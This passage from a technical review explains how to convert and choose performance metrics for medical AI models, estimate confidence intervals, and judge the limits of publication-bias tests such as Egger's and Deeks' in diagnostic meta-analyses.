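Sometimes one name refers to different formulas. "Average precision" normally involves PPV, but Reinke and colleagues found that a well-known 2018 competition on outlining cells replaced PPV with true positives / (true positives + false positives + false negatives), the formula for IoU. Later papers copied both the name and the formula. With the counts from the earlier example, PPV is 0.78 and the replacement is 0.68. Conversely, three of 138 competitions unknowingly ranked models on two versions of the same metric.

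### Which metrics can be converted

Reviewers can convert some metrics exactly if the paper gives the right extra facts.

| The paper reports | The reviewer also needs | The reviewer can then calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | Prevalence | PPV, accuracy, F1 and Matthews correlation |
| Sensitivity and PPV | Nothing | F1 |
| Sensitivity and PPV | Prevalence | Specificity |
| F1 and sensitivity | Nothing | PPV |
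| Accuracy and sensitivity | Prevalence | Specificity |
| Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| AUC | The ROC curve | Sensitivity at a chosen specificity |
| Average precision | The ROC curve and a new prevalence | Approximate average precision at the new prevalence |
| Dice for one image | Nothing | IoU for that image |
| Mean Dice | The score for each image | Mean IoU |
| Macro-averaged sensitivity | Sensitivity and number of patients for each class | Micro-averaged sensitivity |
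| Average over images | The score for each image and which patient it came from | Average over patients |

For example, the earlier model with a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.92 had a PPV of 0.78 when 25% of patients were ill. If only 5% were ill, the formula gives a PPV of 0.36. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may change if the patients in the new group are harder or easier to classify. A reviewer who knows the numbers of ill and healthy patients can also use several of these conversions to rebuild the two-by-two table.

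The AUC row requires the whole curve because many curves have the same area. An AUC of 0.92 corresponds to 64% sensitivity at 95% specificity if the scores of ill and healthy people have equal spread. If the ill patients' scores have twice the spread, the same AUC corresponds to 78% sensitivity at that specificity. A reviewer who converts an AUC without the curve therefore has to guess how the scores are distributed.

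### Guidance on choosing metrics

Two groups have published detailed guidance on which metrics researchers should report. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022; final journal version 2024) covers image analysis. Its consortium of 73 experts used a Delphi process, in which members answer repeated surveys until they largely agree. Each part of the main recommendation had more than 75% support.

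Researchers who follow the guidance first describe their task, such as whether the structures are small, one class is rare or some errors are worse than others. They then use flowcharts to choose several metrics that measure different things. For segmentation, they are usually advised to combine an overlap metric such as Dice with one that measures the distance between boundaries. For finding lesions, Maier-Hein and colleagues reject accuracy, specificity and AUC because these depend on the number of places where a lesion correctly wasn't found, which nobody can count.

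*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) assesses 32 measures for models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It applies two criteria. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that on average no model can score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. Second, the measure should either describe statistical performance alone or account correctly for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and only F1 meets neither.

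Recalibrating ADNEX shows why the first criterion matters. It improved the predicted probabilities but lowered both accuracy and F1. Using a 10% cut-off implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, but accuracy and F1 give both errors equal weight. Net benefit, which uses the 9-to-1 ratio, hardly changed.

The two sets of guidance disagree on several common metrics.

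| Metric | Image-analysis guidance | Prediction-model guidance |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Default choice for classification | Essential |
| Average precision | An alternative when classes are very unequal | Inadvisable |
| F1 and its variants | Suitable for many tasks | Inadvisable |
| Balanced accuracy, Matthews correlation | Suitable for some tasks | Inadvisable |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Suitable for some tasks | Optional, but only together |
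| Calibration | If the task requires reliable probabilities | Calibration plot essential |
| Net benefit | If costs and benefits determine the cut-off | Essential, or a similar measure |

The prediction-model guidance also requires a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the outcome.

Five of the 14 people who wrote the prediction-model guidance also worked on *Metrics Reloaded*, so this isn't simply a dispute between rival groups. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. The argument for proper measures is strong when a doctor will act on a probability, but weaker when a model only outlines a tumour or marks lesions. Van Calster and colleagues explicitly make no claims about lesion detection and similar tasks where true negatives are unclear. The two sets of guidance still conflict on models that estimate the probability of disease from a scan, because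 both apply to them.

Recommendations also differ on how to choose a cut-off. Maier-Hein and colleagues allow teams to fix one metric and report another, such as specificity at 95% sensitivity, if they choose the cut-off on separate data. Reviewers could then compare studies at the same sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues reject minimum sensitivities as a basis for clinical decisions, because reaching 95% might require a cut-off that flags far too many healthy people. Researchers could satisfy both recommendations by using a clinical cut-off for their main result and also reporting specificity at a standard sensitivity.

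Some reviews could become harder if studies report only the measures recommended in the prediction-model guidance, because reviewers may not be able to recover a two-by-two table from AUC, two plots and net benefit. Under the image-analysis guidance, teams that use a cut-off should publish the full table. Van Calster and colleagues also say that researchers should avoid directly comparing models tested on different datasets, even with the recommended measures, but reviewers of published studies usually have to make such comparisons.

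There is little evidence yet on whether researchers are following the guidance. The MICCAI count is mainly a baseline because neither set of guidance had been published in a journal by the 2023 meeting, although *Metrics Reloaded* had been available as a preprint since 2022. In that count, only 1.9% of segmentation papers used normalised surface distance, the boundary metric that Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend by default when experts' outlines are imprecise. The older Hausdorff distance, which a single stray pixel can change greatly, appeared in 29.2%.

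At least one later paper draws on related work. The organisers of the gullet competition cited the article on pitfalls by Reinke and colleagues, which accompanies *Metrics Reloaded*, when explaining why common metrics can mislead for a rare condition. But one competition is weak evidence about ordinary papers, and the prediction-model guidance appeared in a journal only in December 2025. Repeating the MICCAI count on papers from 2025 and 2026 would be a simple way to measure whether researchers have changed what they report.

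## Missing confidence intervals and the uncertainty they hide

Two studies can test equally good models on similar patients, use the same metric and cut-off, and still report different results because one test set happens to contain easier cases. A confidence interval shows how far a result could plausibly differ from the model's true performance by chance. Many papers leave it out, though reviewers can often calculate it from other numbers in the paper.

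### Intervals for the 200-patient example

In the earlier example, the model flagged 42 of 50 ill patients, a sensitivity of 0.84. With 50 other patients from the same population, it might have flagged 39 or 45. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true value. For a proportion p measured on n people:

centre = (p + z² / 2n) / (1 + z² / n)

half-width = z / (1 + z² / n) × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)

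For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With a sensitivity of p = 0.84 and n = 50 ill patients, the centre is 0.816 and the half-width is 0.101. The interval runs from 0.71 to 0.92, so the model may miss anywhere from 8% to 29% of ill patients.

Many textbooks teach the simpler Wald interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which is unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1. If the model had flagged all 50 ill patients, the Wald interval would run from 1 to 1, as if there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would run from 0.93 to 1. If it had flagged 48 of the 50, the Wald interval would extend to 1.01, although sensitivity cannot exceed 1.

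AUC needs a different formula, because it compares pairs of patients and each patient belongs to many pairs. Hanley and McNeil published a common approximation in 1982. For an AUC of A, measured on m ill and n healthy people:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

SE is the standard error. Q₁ estimates the chance that two random ill people both score higher than one random healthy person, and Q₂ the chance that one random ill person scores higher than two random healthy people. For an AUC of 0.93 measured on 50 ill and 150 healthy people, Q₁ is 0.869, Q₂ is 0.896 and the standard error is 0.026. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 0.98.

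This interval is symmetrical, but an AUC of 0.93 has more room to be too high than too low, because the maximum is 1. Reviewers can allow for this by working on the logit scale:

logit(A) = ln(A / (1 − A)), with standard error SE / (A(1 − A))

Here the logit is 2.59 and its standard error is 0.39. The limits are 1.81 and 3.36, which convert back to AUCs of 0.86 and 0.97.

| Metric | Result | 95% CI |
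|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 42/50 = 0.84 | 0.71 to 0.92 |
| Specificity | 138/150 = 0.92 | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| PPV | 42/54 = 0.78 | 0.65 to 0.87 |
| Accuracy | 180/200 = 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| AUC (logit scale) | 0.93 | 0.86 to 0.97 |

Suppose a second paper reports an AUC of 0.89 for another model, tested on a different group of 50 ill and 150 healthy patients. Its standard error is 0.032. The difference between the two AUCs is 0.04, with a standard error of √(0.026² + 0.032²) = 0.041, so the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.12. A reviewer could not tell from these two studies which model is better.

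### When a paper gives no standard error

Hanley and McNeil's formula needs only the AUC and the numbers of ill and healthy people, so reviewers can use it to estimate a confidence interval when a paper gives none. The result is approximate because the formula assumes that the scores follow a particular kind of distribution.

Reviewers need the numbers of both ill and healthy patients because the smaller group limits the precision of the AUC. An AUC of 0.93 on 200 patients has a standard error of 0.019 if 100 of them are ill, but 0.056 if only 10 are. If a paper gives only the total, the reviewer has to guess between values that differ threefold.

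If a paper gives a 95% confidence interval but no standard error, the reviewer can calculate the standard error by dividing the interval's width by 3.92. For an AUC near 1, it is better to convert both limits to logits first, although rounding in the reported limits can then affect the result. For example, the limits 0.86 and 0.97 in the table give a standard error of 0.42 on the logit scale, when the true figure was 0.39.

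### Variation that the interval leaves out

The intervals above cover chance variation in which patients the team tested. They assume that the model won't change and that future patients will come from the same population. For example, a narrow interval around the US AUC of Do and colleagues' sepsis model would not have included its much lower AUC in Berlin. Confidence intervals also don't correct for selection. If a team reports the best of ten models, the whole interval will tend to be too high.

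Retraining is another source of variation. Deep learning usually starts from random weights and processes the training cases in random order, so training twice on the same data produces two different models. Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, retrained published algorithms seven or ten times each without changing the training or test data. The AUCs of the best and worst runs differed by 2.3% for prostate cancer, 3.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.7% for malignant lung nodules. Each algorithm already combined the outputs of at least five models, which should have reduced some of the variation between runs.

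The team then used paired bootstrapping, a common significance test, to compare runs of the same algorithm. Both runs in each pair used the same training method, so about 5% of the comparisons should have had a p-value below 0.05, but 26 of 174 (15%) did. Researchers who made a useless change to their training method and ran this test once could therefore easily conclude that the change had helped.

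Variation between training runs adds little to the uncertainty of a result from a small test set, but it can be the main source of uncertainty with a large one. The pancreatic cancer model's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.012 between runs. Combining this with the standard error of 0.026 from the 200-patient example gives √(0.026² + 0.012²) = 0.029, only slightly more than the standard error alone. With 5,000 patients, the standard error from the test set would fall to 0.005, but the combined figure would be 0.013.

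Whether to include variation between training runs depends on the claim. Bosma and colleagues point out that a hospital using one finished model needs to know how well that model performs. Variation between runs matters when researchers claim that their method of building models is better. They can account for it by training each method several times, but Bosma and colleagues' larger algorithms took about 180 hours of GPU time per run.

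### Why the spread across folds is no substitute

Teams that use cross-validation often report the standard deviation of the scores across folds, the different parts of the data. In a result such as "0.90 ± 0.02", the 0.02 is this standard deviation. The result looks like a confidence interval, but readers can't safely turn the 0.02 into an interval for the average score.

The usual calculation divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of folds. This would be valid if the folds gave independent scores. In five-fold cross-validation, however, any two training sets share three-quarters of their cases, so the models resemble each other and their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If k folds have scores with a correlation of ρ, the usual calculation gives a standard error that is too small by a factor of about:

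√[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (1 − ρ)]

With five folds and a correlation of only 0.2, the true standard error is 1.5 times the calculated one. Researchers can't estimate the correlation from a single round of cross-validation, so they can't apply this correction.

*Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of models that predict drug activity, used simulation to count how often 95% intervals around the mean AUC from three folds contained the true AUC. The intervals were often too narrow, which the paper attributes to the overlap in training data.

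Cross-validation is still useful. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) describes the way researchers split the data as the largest source of random variation when they compare algorithms. Averaging over several splits gives a more stable score than relying on one, but it is difficult to estimate how stable the average is.

### Several images per patient

The standard formulas also assume that the test cases are independent. Images from one patient usually aren't, because a patient with unusual anatomy may be hard to classify in every image. If each patient contributes k images and the results for one patient's images have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of:

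√(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 200 cases in the example were images from 50 patients, four from each, with a correlation of 0.5. The standard error would be 1.6 times as large, and the 200 images would provide only as much information as 80 independent ones. The interval for an accuracy of 0.90 would widen from 0.85–0.93 to 0.81–0.95.

André and colleagues warn that ignoring this clustering generally makes confidence intervals too narrow, though by how much depends on many factors. Teams with access to the data can avoid much of the problem by treating each patient's images as a single unit when calculating the interval. A reviewer would need to know at least the number of patients.

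### Segmentation papers from one conference

*Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference. More than half (54.8%) gave no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals. About a fifth reported a standard deviation, but most of these didn't explain how it was calculated. Yet 83% of all the papers claimed that their method outperformed existing ones.

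The team wanted to know how wide the missing intervals would have been. An interval for a mean Dice score requires the standard deviation of the scores across images, which most papers hadn't given. But the standard deviation tends to be small when the mean is high, because scores close to the maximum have little room to vary. The team fitted a curve to this relationship, using results from 19 models in an earlier competition with ten segmentation tasks:

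ln(SD) = 2.0310 + 0.0726 × D − 0.0008 × D²

D is the mean Dice score in percent. For a mean of 90%, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The interval is then:

D ± t × SD / √n

Here n is the number of test images and t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from few cases. With 62 images, t is 2.00 and the interval runs from 88% to 92%.

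The team could reconstruct confidence intervals for 77 papers. The median width was 0.03, three times the median gap of 0.01 between the best method and the runner-up. The widest interval spanned 0.31. In 65% of the papers, the runner-up's mean fell inside the best method's interval.

The estimated standard deviations are less certain than the formula suggests. Christodoulou and colleagues checked their method on 56 other competitions and found a median difference of 0.0024 between the estimated and actual interval widths. This suggests little systematic error, but individual intervals could still be far off. One peer reviewer of their paper thought the approximation had not been validated enough and asked for a measure of how well the estimated values matched the true ones.

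Reviewers who use the formula also face a rounding problem. The paper prints the last coefficient as 0.0008, and for a mean Dice of 90% the formula multiplies it by 8,100. The unrounded coefficient could be anywhere from 0.00075 to 0.00085, which gives standard deviations from about 5 to 12 points. The team has published its code, which is a safer starting point than the printed equation.

The overlap in 65% of papers doesn't show that the best method's lead was due to chance, because the methods share test images and an easy set raises both scores. Christodoulou and colleagues say their intervals describe the reliability of each score, and that comparing two methods is a separate question.

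### How likely the runner-up is to be as good

In a later paper, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou and colleagues calculated the probability that a paper's second-ranked model is truly at least as good as the first, given the published results. They used a Bayesian method, which updates a starting assumption about the models with the test data. Their starting assumption favoured neither model.

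Suppose model A has an accuracy of 0.85 and model B 0.84 on the same 500 images, and both are right on 400 of them (80%). Then A alone is right on 25 images, B alone is right on 20, and both are wrong on 55. Only the 45 images on which one model is right and the other wrong can show which is better, and a split of 25 to 20 could easily arise by chance. To calculate the probability, the team draws many plausible pairs of values from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about several proportions at once:

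(p₁, p₂) from Dirichlet(x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1, n − x₁ − x₂ + 2)

Here x₁ = 25 and x₂ = 20 are the numbers of images that only A and only B get right, n = 500 is the total number of images, and p₁ and p₂ are the corresponding true shares. The probability that B is at least as good as A is the share of draws in which p₁ is no larger than p₂, which is about 23%. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, the counts would be 200 and 160, and the probability would be about 2%.

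The team found that this probability was over 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers it analysed. It was over 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. These percentages cover only the papers that gave enough information, which were 43 of the 126 classification papers and 131 of the 221 segmentation papers.

A claim with more than a 5% probability of being false can be true. In the example with 500 images, A still has a 77% chance of being the better model. The result shows that most of these papers lacked strong evidence for their ranking. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test.

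### The assumption about agreement between models

The calculation depends on how often two models are right on the same images, which Christodoulou and colleagues call congruence. Papers rarely report it, so the team estimated it by testing five types of model on 12 classification tasks. The median share of images that both models classified correctly was 67%, with quartiles of 47% and 83%. The team applied the median to every classification paper and reports that the conclusions held when it repeated the analysis with each quartile.

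The same value can't fit every paper, because the two models' accuracies limit how often both can be right. If the accuracies are 0.85 and 0.84, both models must be right on between 69% (0.85 + 0.84 − 1) and 84% of images. When an assumed value was impossible for a paper, the team replaced it with the nearest possible one. For this pair, both 47% and 67% would become 69%.

| Share of 500 images both models get right | Only A right | Only B right | Probability that B is at least as good |
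|---|---|---|---|
| 69% (minimum) | 80 | 75 | 34% |
| 80% | 25 | 20 | 23% |
| 83% (upper quartile) | 10 | 5 | 11% |
| 84% (maximum) | 5 | 0 | 2% |

The minimum occurs when the two models never misclassify the same image. This is unlikely because some images are hard for every model, and assuming it makes the claim look weaker than it probably is. For accuracies of 0.95 and 0.94, the minimum is 89%, which would replace all three assumed values, so the sensitivity analysis would give the same result for each.

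The finding that most classification papers exceed 5% is less vulnerable to this problem than the finding that 58% exceed 30%. With 500 images and a gap of one percentage point, the probability exceeds 5% if B is right on at least two images that A gets wrong, but it reaches 30% only if the models disagree on many more.

For segmentation, congruence is the correlation r between the two models' Dice scores on the same images. The probability is:

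T(√n × (mean of B − mean of A) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2r × s_A × s_B))

T is the cumulative t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and s_A and s_B are the standard deviations, which the team often had to estimate from the mean Dice. Suppose the mean Dice scores are 0.90 and 0.89 on 62 images. The printed formula gives standard deviations of 0.080 and 0.086. The probability is then about 13% with the median correlation of 0.67, about 19% with the lower quartile of 0.44, and about 6% with the upper quartile of 0.82.

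Teams could make these assumptions unnecessary by publishing each model's result for every test image. If they are comparing two classifiers, A and B, they could publish just the number of images that only A classified correctly and the number that only B did.

### Which interval methods are reliable

In small test sets, some methods produce 95% intervals that contain the true value well under 95% of the time. André and colleagues measured this shortfall for 19 models on each of 24 imaging tasks. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's actual results and treated it as the truth. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets from it, calculated an interval from each one, and measured the intervals' coverage, which is the share that contained the true value.

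Several of the methods use the bootstrap. A computer draws 200 cases at random from the 200 in the test set, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then recalculates the metric. It repeats this thousands of times. The percentile bootstrap takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Other versions adjust these limits.

| Method | Performance |
|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | Reliable across the widest range of settings |
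| BCa bootstrap (corrects for bias and skew) | Often the best bootstrap for a mean, but fails badly for a median |
| Basic bootstrap | Usually the least reliable bootstrap |
| t interval | Best for a mean Dice score from about ten images |
| Wilson | Best for accuracy from fewer than about 25 images |
| Wald | Poor |
| Clopper–Pearson ("exact") | Intervals wider than necessary |
| Hoeffding | Typically over three times as wide as the percentile bootstrap |

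The choice of interval method matters most in very small test sets. For a mean Dice from ten images, the t interval had 92.5% coverage, compared with 88% to 89% for the bootstraps. By about 50 images, BCa was as reliable as the t interval, and the percentile bootstrap was almost as reliable. André and colleagues warn against relying on software defaults, because SciPy, a popular Python library, defaults to BCa.

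No method worked well when a class was very rare. In one task, 2% of images belonged to the smaller class, so a test set of 50 would contain one such image on average and often none. For balanced accuracy, the nominal 95% intervals for one model contained the true value only 8% of the time. The bootstrap can't estimate how much results vary within a class from a single example.

The true values in these experiments came from fitted distributions, so coverage in real populations could differ, but the main findings stayed the same when the team changed how it fitted the distributions.

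Computing time is a poor reason to omit a confidence interval, since a bootstrap for the AUC of 1,000 cases took 23 seconds on a 2021 laptop. Reviewers usually can't run a bootstrap themselves because it requires the model's output for every case, so they have to rely on formulas such as Wilson's.

### How large a test set needs to be

For a proportion p, the approximate number of cases needed for a margin of ±w is:

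n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

To measure a sensitivity of about 0.84 to within ±0.05, a team needs 207 ill patients. The whole test set must then contain about 830 people if 25% of them are ill, or about 4,100 if 5% are. A paper's total number of patients can therefore mislead readers about how precisely it measured sensitivity.

In André and colleagues' experiments, a typical model needed about 250 images to measure mean Dice with a confidence interval 0.05 wide, and about 1,000 for balanced accuracy to the same precision. For AUC, 1,000 images weren't enough. Segmentation needs fewer images because each one receives a detailed score, while a classification is only right or wrong. The requirements also varied between models and tasks, and a quarter of the segmentation cases needed fewer than 50 images.

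Showing that one model is slightly better than another can require a much larger test set. The papers in *False Promises* that had a test set used a median of 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that supporting a typical lead of 0.01 would take at least eight times as many images for classification (about 4,000) and ten times as many for segmentation (about 620).

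With enough images, even a trivial difference between models becomes statistically significant, so a larger test set can't show whether the lead is useful. Christodoulou and colleagues (2024) suggest borrowing superiority margins from clinical trials. Researchers would decide in advance how large an improvement has to be to matter to patients, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above that margin.

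### Rules for regulated devices

Companies that want to sell medical AI in the United States face stronger expectations than academic teams. André and colleagues write that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires confidence intervals in submissions for AI-enabled devices, but "requires" may be too strong. They cite draft FDA guidance from January 2025, whose title describes its contents as recommendations. FDA guidance generally doesn't bind companies, though they have good reason to follow it when they need the agency's permission to sell a product.

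Christodoulou and colleagues trace the FDA's emphasis on variability and confidence intervals to several documents that predate the draft, including 2007 guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests. They also cite two federal regulations, one on software that helps diagnose lesions suspected of being cancerous and one on software that analyses medical images.

Some fields have voluntary guidelines on reporting uncertainty. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, covers confidence intervals, and the 2021 reproducibility checklist for MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, includes a measure of variation, such as error bars, alongside the average. Yet most segmentation papers at MICCAI 2023 gave no such measure. Machine learning more broadly has a similar problem. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, a review of the 2019 reproducibility programme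 found that researchers marked error bars as not applicable to their results in 36% of papers.

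## Tests for publication bias and their limits

Reviewers can't read unpublished studies, but they can check whether the published ones show signs of selection. Most tests for publication bias look for a small-study effect, a pattern in which smaller studies report better results. Selection can produce this pattern, but so can other factors, and sometimes selection produces no visible pattern.

### How selection leaves a trace

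Suppose many teams test models that all have a true accuracy of 0.75, and only results of 0.80 or more reach a journal. A model can pass this threshold only by luck, and luck has more influence in a small test set. With 40 test cases, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40) = 0.068. With 400, it is 0.022. If results follow a normal distribution, then:

average published result = μ + σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (γ − μ) / σ

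Here μ is the true accuracy, σ is the standard error, γ is the threshold for publication, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The share of studies that pass the threshold is 1 − Φ(z). With 40 test cases, z is 0.73, so 23% of studies pass. Their average accuracy is 0.75 + 0.068 × 1.31 = 0.84.

| Test cases | Share published | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 23% | 0.84 |
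| 100 | 12% | 0.82 |
| 400 | 1% | 0.81 |

Every published result is too high, and results from small studies are the most inflated. The normal distribution is only an approximation, and counting whole patients gives a publication rate of 30% and a published average of 0.83 for studies with 40 cases. The bias would be easier to detect if journals accepted large studies regardless of their results, because the published average for studies with 400 cases would then be 0.75.

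Statisticians call this kind of selection "truncation" because it cuts off part of the distribution and leaves no record of how many results are missing.

### Funnel plots, Egger's test and Deeks' test

A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its result on the horizontal axis and its size or precision on the vertical axis. Large studies cluster near the average at the top, and small ones scatter more widely below. Without bias, the points should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with poor results are missing, one bottom corner of the funnel is empty.

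Egger's test replaces the visual judgement with a regression. For diagnostic tests, reviewers usually regress the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio on its standard error, giving more weight to precise studies. A slope clearly different from zero means the results vary with the precision of the studies.

The standard error is a poor measure of study size for diagnostic tests, because it also depends on how accurate the test is:

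standard error = √(1/TP + 1/FP + 1/FN + 1/TN)

TP, FP, FN and TN are the four counts in the two-by-two table. In the earlier example of 200 patients, the log odds ratio is ln(60.4) = 4.10 and its standard error is 0.49. Suppose a better model, tested on the same 200 patients, misses only 2 ill people and wrongly flags 3 healthy ones. Its log odds ratio is 7.07, and its standard error rises to 0.93 because two of the counts are small. Egger's test would treat the better result as less precise, which looks like a small-study effect even though both models were tested on the same patients.

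Deeks' test avoids this by using the effective sample size, which depends only on the numbers of ill people (n₁) and healthy people (n₂):

effective sample size = 4 × n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

For 50 ill and 150 healthy patients, the effective sample size is 4 × 50 × 150 / 200 = 150. It is below 200 because unequal groups give less precise results, and with only 10 ill patients among the 200 it would be 38. Deeks' test regresses the log odds ratio on one over the square root of the effective sample size, so the example has a horizontal position of 1/√150 = 0.082 and a vertical position of 4.10. The better model has the same horizontal position. A positive slope means that smaller studies report higher accuracy.

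The choice of test can change the result. van Enst, Ochodo and colleagues (2014), in *Investigation of publication bias in meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, ran several tests on 92 meta-analyses. In 66% of them, Egger's and Deeks' tests agreed on whether there was significant asymmetry, which is no better than chance. Egger's test agreed more often (87%) with Begg's, a rank correlation test that also relies on the variance of the odds ratio.

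Reviewers seldom used Deeks' test, which was designed for diagnostic data. Of 114 diagnostic reviews that van Enst and colleagues examined, 12 used Deeks' test alone and 18 used Egger's test alone. Van Enst and colleagues warn that Egger's test often gives false positives when cut-offs, prevalence or accuracy differ between studies, especially if the diagnostic odds ratio is above 38. The ratio in the 200-patient example is 60.

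### Low power and high heterogeneity

Deeks' test gives fewer false alarms, but it can easily miss real selection. For example, *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder* (2026) reported a slope of 7.8 (p = 0.504) in its main analysis of 26 studies. The standard error was about 11.5, so the slope would have needed to reach about 24 to be significant. At that slope, studies with 40 test cases would have odds ratios about 13 times as high as studies with 400.

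The truncation example would produce a slope of only about 4, assuming equal sensitivity and specificity and equal numbers of ill and healthy people. A review like this one would therefore probably miss selection that removed 77% of the small studies and 99% of the large ones.

*Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots* simulated treatment trials and also found that Egger's test has low power. The test detects publication bias at least half the time only when the bias is extreme or there are many studies, such as more than 50.

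Kicinski, in *How does under-reporting of negative and inconclusive results affect the false-positive rate*, simulated trials of treatments that had no effect on average. When significant positive results were four times as likely as others to enter a meta-analysis, none of eight funnel-plot methods detected the bias more than 15% of the time. When they were ten times as likely, no method detected it more than 30% of the time.

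Passing the test also gave little reassurance. Kicinski found that false conclusions that the treatment worked were almost as common in meta-analyses where a test detected no bias as in the full set.

These simulations may understate how well these tests work in machine-learning reviews. Selection in the simulations depended on statistical significance, but almost any model with an odds ratio of 60 is significantly better than chance. A team is more likely to withhold a model because its accuracy is disappointing, and Kicinski notes that funnel-plot methods can work well when the most unfavourable results are missing.

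By contrast, heterogeneity hides any slope that selection creates, because studies of medical models vary widely for reasons unrelated to their size. Cochrane, which produces and sets standards for systematic reviews, warns in its handbook for diagnostic reviews that Deeks' test has low power when studies are heterogeneous. Van Enst and colleagues point out that such heterogeneity is normal in diagnostic reviews.

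### Asymmetry without missing studies

A significant result is also hard to interpret because the tests detect asymmetry but not its cause. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, therefore advise reviewers to report asymmetry as a small-study effect.

Case mix is a likely alternative cause for medical models. A small study may compare patients who have obvious disease with healthy volunteers, while a large one uses routine hospital records that include many doubtful cases. The small study would then report higher accuracy even if every team published all its results. *Diagnostic accuracy of circulating microRNAs and lipidomic biomarkers*, a review of blood tests for breast cancer, lists differences in patients and controls among the factors that can look like publication bias when they vary with study size.

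One or two unusual studies can also cause asymmetry. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* (2026) found significant asymmetry among 12 studies (p = 0.022), mainly because of two small ones. One of the two had 100 patients, six of them ill, and its model classified everyone correctly.

A perfect result has an infinite odds ratio, so reviewers usually add 0.5 to each count before calculating the ratio. This gives a log odds ratio of 7.8 for this study. If the model had missed one of the six ill patients, the log odds ratio would have been 6.5. The reviewers declined to call the asymmetry publication bias, which seems right when one patient can move a point that far.

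Reviewers can sometimes use unpublished work to check whether publication bias explains the asymmetry. *Magnetic resonance imaging for individual prediction of treatment response* (2021), a review of models that predict whether depression treatment will work, also found significant asymmetry (p = 0.044). The reviewers then looked at 22 conference abstracts they had excluded for lack of data. These reported accuracies from 73% to 95%, similar to those in the included studies. This doesn't suggest that poor results had stayed out of journals, though teams with the worst results may not have written an abstract either.

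The result of Deeks' test can also depend on which studies reviewers include. The autism review ran the test on four versions of the same analysis.

| Studies included | Number | Slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 26 | 7.8 | 0.504 |
| Independent datasets only | 21 | 16.1 | below 0.001 |
| Without models that the reviewers had picked as best | 23 | 5.4 | 0.655 |
| Clearly defined reference standards only | 16 | −16.8 | 0.075 |

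The second version is arguably the best of the four, because studies that share a dataset are not independent evidence. It showed a strong small-study effect. In the last version the slope was negative, meaning smaller studies tended to report lower accuracy, although this could have been due to chance.

### How learning curves can hide selection

A machine-learning model usually improves with more training data, whereas a blood test is equally accurate whether researchers try it on 40 people or 400. Large machine-learning studies should therefore report higher accuracy than small ones. This can cancel the effect of selective publication, which makes small studies report higher accuracy.

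Suppose teams with little data build models with a true accuracy of 0.75 and test them on 40 cases, while teams with plenty of data build models with a true accuracy of 0.84 and test them on 400. Again, only results of 0.80 or more are published.

| Test cases | True accuracy | Share published | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.75 | 23% | 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.84 | 99% | 0.84 |

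More than three-quarters of the small studies are missing, and the rest overstate accuracy by 0.09 on average. A test that looks for a slope between accuracy and study size can't detect this, however many studies the review includes, because published accuracy doesn't change with study size.

A symmetrical funnel plot is weaker evidence against publication bias in studies of machine learning than in studies of a blood test. If nobody withheld results, some asymmetry opposite to the kind publication bias causes would be normal.

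### Two reviews with opposite test results

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence models for imaging detection of hepatic steatosis* (Nivethitha, Daniel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 19 studies of models that detect fat in the liver. Pooled sensitivity was 91% and specificity 92%. Deeks' test gave a p-value of 0.55, and the reviewers concluded there was no evidence of small-study effects.

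Deeks' test had little chance of finding publication bias. I², the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain, was 99.99% for sensitivity and 99.97% for specificity. One study also supplied 304,145 of the 344,266 participants in the wider review. It was probably among the 19 studies, since the review lists its two-by-two table. If so, it would have dominated the regression, because Deeks' test weights studies by effective sample size. Two of the smallest studies each had 55 patients from Poland and may have used the same ones.

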